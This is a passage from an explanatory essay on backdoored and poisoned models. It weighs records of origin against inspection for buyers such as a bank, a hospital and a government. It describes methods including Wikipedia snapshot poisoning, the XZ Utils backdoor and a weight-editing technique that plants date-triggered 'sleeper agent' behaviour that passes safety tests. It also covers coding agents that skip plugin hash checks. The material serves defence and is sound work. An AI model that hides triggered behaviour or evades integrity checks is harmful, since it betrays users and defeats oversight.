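2. The bank picks its own random string, b, and publishes it.
3. The supplier reveals a, and the bank checks it against the hash.
4. They compare the strings digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

If a is 1011 and b is 0110, the seed is 1101. The supplier had to fix a before seeing b, and the bank had to choose b before seeing a, so the seed is random as long as either of them was honest. A supplier who dislikes the result can refuse to reveal a, and the bank should treat a refusal as a failed check.

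A public program then turns the seed into all the random numbers used in training. If the tampered layer stays fixed during training, as in these backdoors, the bank can generate the correct layer from the seed and compare it with the one it received, without repeating any training. If training adjusts every layer, the bank has to either rerun the training from the seed or get a proof that covers the training from the seed onward.

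Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data and a 32-bit number that the trainer adds, so the trainer can try about 4 billion seeds and keep a favourite. That is far too few to find the lattice pattern by chance, but drawing the seed jointly removes the choice altogether.

These remedies still need an agreed training procedure. A supplier that designs the procedure can choose the architecture, settings and data, and a proof that it followed its own design doesn't show that it made those choices honestly.

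### A perfect record of poisoned data

Suppose the dishonest branch signs its 500 invented loan records, the bank hashes them, and the supplier trains the classifier on exactly this data with jointly drawn random numbers. The classifier has a backdoor even though every signature is valid, the proof of training is correct, and the record of origin accurately shows how the backdoor was introduced.

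Carlini and colleagues found a way to poison the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. An attacker can predict roughly when the snapshot program will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in the English edition, leaving aside defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. A hash would show only that the snapshot, including its poisoned articles, had not changed. They suggest holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it, or having the program visit articles in random order.

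An insider planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer with the right to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions containing the backdoor, both signed with Tan's key. On some systems, the login service SSH loaded the altered code, which let the attacker run commands on the machine. The backdoor ran only commands signed by the attacker, the same protection that Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem relies on.

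The signatures on the two releases were genuine. A check of the build process might have helped a little, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but missing from the public source code. But such differences were common, and a maintainer could have added the script to the source too, where the rest of the backdoor was already disguised as test files.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March because SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. The records became useful after Freund raised the alarm, because they showed developers which other changes Tan had made, so they could review them.

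## When records of origin must replace inspection

As the XZ backdoor shows, neither records nor inspection is reliable alone, so a buyer has to decide when to insist on records. The argument for insisting has three premises:

1. The party who may be hostile also trained the model.
2. The buyer has no trusted model or data to compare it with.
3. A single activation of a backdoor would be intolerable.

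If all three hold, no inspection result is good enough, and the buyer's confidence has to come from knowing how the supplier made the model.

Suppose a bank thinks a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and wants to reduce that to one in a million before connecting the model to its payment system. An inspection that raises no false alarms achieves this only if it misses no more than about one backdoor in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that miss rate, testers would have to try the inspection on about 30,000 backdoored models and catch every one. Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800. Catching all of those would reduce the bank's risk to about one in 26,000, and only if the supplier's backdoor resembled those in the test. A hostile supplier can test backdoors against the published detectors and deliver one that they miss.

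The argument shows that inspection is insufficient, but an adequate record of origin may not exist. If nobody can produce one, the bank has to refuse the model or keep it away from the payment system.

### Taking away one premise at a time

If the hostile party only contributed data and the bank trains the model itself, the bank is in a much stronger position. It can screen the data, draw its own random numbers and combine the votes of separately trained models. But inspection may still not be enough. To expose the invented tractor loans, the bank would need a record of the loans, rather than of the training.

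If the bank has a trusted earlier version of the model, it can look for suspicious changes. But to trust that version, the bank needs a record of origin showing who made it and that nobody has altered it since.

Inspection is most useful when the bank can tolerate a backdoor being activated. Suppose the loan classifier passes a scan that leaves a 1 in 800 chance of a backdoor. If the bank's auditors would notice the fraud after 100 bad loans of $27,413 each, the bank would lose at most $2.7 million, and the expected loss is about $3,400. A bank that saves far more than that by using the classifier has little reason to demand a costly proof of training.

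### A supply-chain attack on coding agents

A single activation of a backdoor can do much more damage in a coding agent (a language model that writes software and runs commands on a computer) than in a loan classifier, which can only approve or deny loans.

In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft paper on attacks during post-training, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset unknowingly creates the backdoor by training on it, but can at least screen the examples. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor, and the developer who downloads it may never see the examples used to train it.

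Two days earlier, Microsoft had published the technique for implanting backdoors without retraining, which its researchers call Lazarus. Pogorelec reports that it alters fewer than ten of a model's neurons and that the model then behaves normally in standard safety tests. The trigger can be as ordinary as a date, such as the start of 2027 (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

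Microsoft advises developers to compare every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. AI agents that Microsoft asked to audit the weights could spot such changes. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at the company, said no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

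Even the original weights help only if they are clean. Hu and colleagues, for example, planted their backdoor before post-training began.

### Four buyers and developers

The premises hold to different degrees for different organisations:

| Organisation | Did the suspected party train the model? | Is there a trusted comparison? | Would one activation be intolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training on web text | No | Rarely | Depends on what customers do with the model |
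| Hospital adopting open weights | Possibly | Only if it trusts an earlier version | Yes for drug doses, no for draft letters |
| Government buying from a supplier it distrusts | Yes | Usually not | Often |
| Developer worried about its own staff | Possibly | Yes, if the insider can't alter the old copies | Depends on what the model controls |

### A developer training on web text

Screening makes an attack harder but can't rule one out. A record of origin could make up for this only if it showed that millions of authors were honest, and nobody can produce such a record.

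In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), American, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies concede that web crawls have no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version to hash. They suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites. By Graf and colleagues' figures, requiring five copies of each planted comment would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs from roughly 190,000 to nearly a million. But the developer would also lose the large amount of honest text that appears on only one site. An attacker who owns many domains could still publish as many copies as needed.

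The agencies advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data to avoid using it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Developers of large language models can hardly follow this advice, because few other sources supply enough text.

The developer can still record each document's address, date and hash. If someone later discovers a trigger, the developer can find the documents that contain it and remove everything from the same source. The record gives no protection against a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

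### A hospital adopting open weights

The hospital can read every weight and run any scanner. Microsoft describes ordinary malware scanning as a first line of defence, but such scanning checks the model's files for malicious code. A backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, so there may be no malicious code to find.

Monitoring the model's accuracy is unlikely to help. If 10 of the hospital's 100,000 patients a year have notes that contain the trigger, the backdoor raises the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. That increase would be too small to see, so the hospital couldn't apply the suggestion from the NSA and its partners that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural changes in the data.

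A signed hash from the publisher would show that the hospital has the genuine file. The record would also have to cover the training data and the training itself to address a backdoor planted before publication. Only the publisher can supply that information, and many publishers of open weights keep their data private. The agencies want model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and they urge caution with models that lack that assurance. Even if the certificate is honest, the data could still contain poison that the publisher missed.

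How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. If the model drafts letters that a doctor reads before sending, the hospital can probably accept the risk. If it recommends drug doses, the hospital needs an independent check, such as a pharmacist's review and dose limits in separate software that the model can't change.

### A government buying from a supplier it distrusts

Inspection may expose a careless attacker, but a clean result is weak evidence that a capable one hasn't tampered with the data or model. A supplier's certificate is no better, since a supplier willing to plant a backdoor would also be willing to sign a false statement. Certificates are more useful with honest suppliers, who have a reason to check their data before accepting legal responsibility for it.

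The record would have to cover the data, the training program, the random numbers and the machines, and the government would need to check each of them without taking the supplier's word. The government could choose the data, draw the random numbers jointly with the supplier and have the training run on machines the supplier doesn't control. It could also pay a rival to repeat the training. This is realistic for a small classifier, but for a large language model the government would be paying for much of the work it wanted to buy.

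Reese and colleagues also conclude that defences must cover the whole supply chain, from the raw data to the model in use, although the aim of their programme was to detect backdoors in finished models.

Some risk remains even with a complete record, because the data the government chose may contain poison. If the supplier refuses to provide any record, the government should keep the model out of any system where a single activation of a backdoor would be intolerable.

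### A developer worried about its own staff

Kobie quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that weight integrity is a concern for models developed in-house as well as those from outside. Lazarus requires the ability to change the stored weights, which an insider may already have and an outsider could get by compromising an account or a storage system.

The developer's investigators can compare checkpoints, but an insider may have tampered with the data long before anyone looks. Banerjee argues that integrity is in some ways harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software, because poisoned examples can corrupt a model without leaving obvious traces. Investigators therefore need a record of who changed what during development.

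The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them. Each person who revises the data signs the change, so no single party can alter the data unnoticed. If the database fails its certificate check when training is due to start, the developer should abort the run and audit the database. A developer could keep the same kind of ledger for code, settings and weights.

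The developer can produce this record itself, as long as nobody who trains the model also controls the ledger. It can also require a second person to approve every change. If 200 employees can each alter the weights alone, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. The chance that at least two do is about 0.02%, if employees turn hostile independently.

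That calculation is too optimistic if one employee recruits another or an attacker steals two accounts. Approval also fails if the second person doesn't understand the change.

### Official guidance and law

The advice from the NSA and its partners is voluntary. Besides the ledger, they ask for hashes of the data, protected hardware for processing it, and quantum-resistant signatures. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and want developers to publish evidence that their filters work.

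Their recommendation to outnumber a few poisoned examples by adding more clean data looks doubtful. Extra clean data gave little protection in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so a developer shouldn't count on diluting the poison.

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST also recommends hashes for downloaded training data. It warns that poison may be very difficult to find in a large body of text, and that scanning files for ordinary software flaws isn't enough to find backdoors. It advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications to limit the damage from harmful outputs.

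The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pretrained components. Providers must also document where their data came from, and regulators can demand access to the datasets. The Act doesn't require a cryptographic record of training.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's classifier, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

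Suppliers already have formats for these records. SPDX, a standard for listing software components, has included fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0 in 2024. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a specification for signing models. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such lists, signatures and attestations improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a system behaves safely.

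### Does a record only move the trust?

Critics can object that a record of origin only shifts trust from the model to whoever signs the record. In June 2026, attackers behind a worm called Miasma hijacked the credentials an automated system used to publish software. They released malicious versions of 32 packages with provenance signatures attached, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

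A few days later, an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's code repositories. The files stole login details when a developer opened the repository in certain AI coding tools. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

A record is also useless if nobody checks it. Marketplaces for coding agents' plugins pin each plugin to a reviewed version by its hash. In September 2026, security researchers disclosed that four major coding agents requested the pinned version but never verified that the code they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). The flaw let attackers run code without any action by the user.

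Even a correct hash check may not be enough, because it doesn't reveal what an add-on's instructions will make an agent do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious add-on in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs add-ons automatically.

These incidents show that a buyer can't rely on a signature alone, but changing whom the buyer trusts can still make an attack harder. The government in the example above would rather rely on a rival supplier than on the one it distrusts, and it is safer still if an attack would require both to cheat, as in a joint draw of random numbers. Inspection also depends on trust, because the buyer has to assume that the supplier's backdoor resembles the ones the detector's developers tested.

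### The burden on small suppliers

Another objection is that demanding records favours large companies. Recording every update slows training, and zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation. A university group may lack the staff or hardware for either. The NSA and its partners also advise buyers to choose reliable providers, and many buyers will take that to mean well-known ones.

However, the cheapest records cost almost nothing. Any supplier can publish a signed hash and a list of its datasets, and a shared platform can record the training for suppliers that can't. Small suppliers may have an advantage if they have fewer secrets to protect. The developers of OPEN-1B opened its whole pretraining run to checking. A company that keeps its data secret can't do this in the same way.

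Buyers can also require more proof for models that could do more harm. A program that controls a power station warrants more proof than one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Limiting what an unverified model can do

Records of origin largely fail for web data, because a developer can prove which pages it used but not that their authors were honest. Since large language models depend on web data, their users need protection that works even if the model has a backdoor.

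For coding agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task requires, running the agent's code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. For the external tools that agents use, Microsoft (2026) advises organisations to keep a list of approved publishers, check the tools' origins where they can and switch on only the tools an agent needs.

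These limits weaken the premise that a single activation would be intolerable. If an agent has no access to passwords and its isolated environment has no network connection, a triggered command can't steal them or download more malicious code. The isolation has to work, but engineers can test it without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

Restricting a model's actions gives less protection when the harm is in its answer. An isolated coding agent can still write a subtle vulnerability into a program that a bank later installs, and a hospital's model can recommend the wrong drug without taking any action. Someone then has to check the answer independently, which may take as much work as doing the task without the model.
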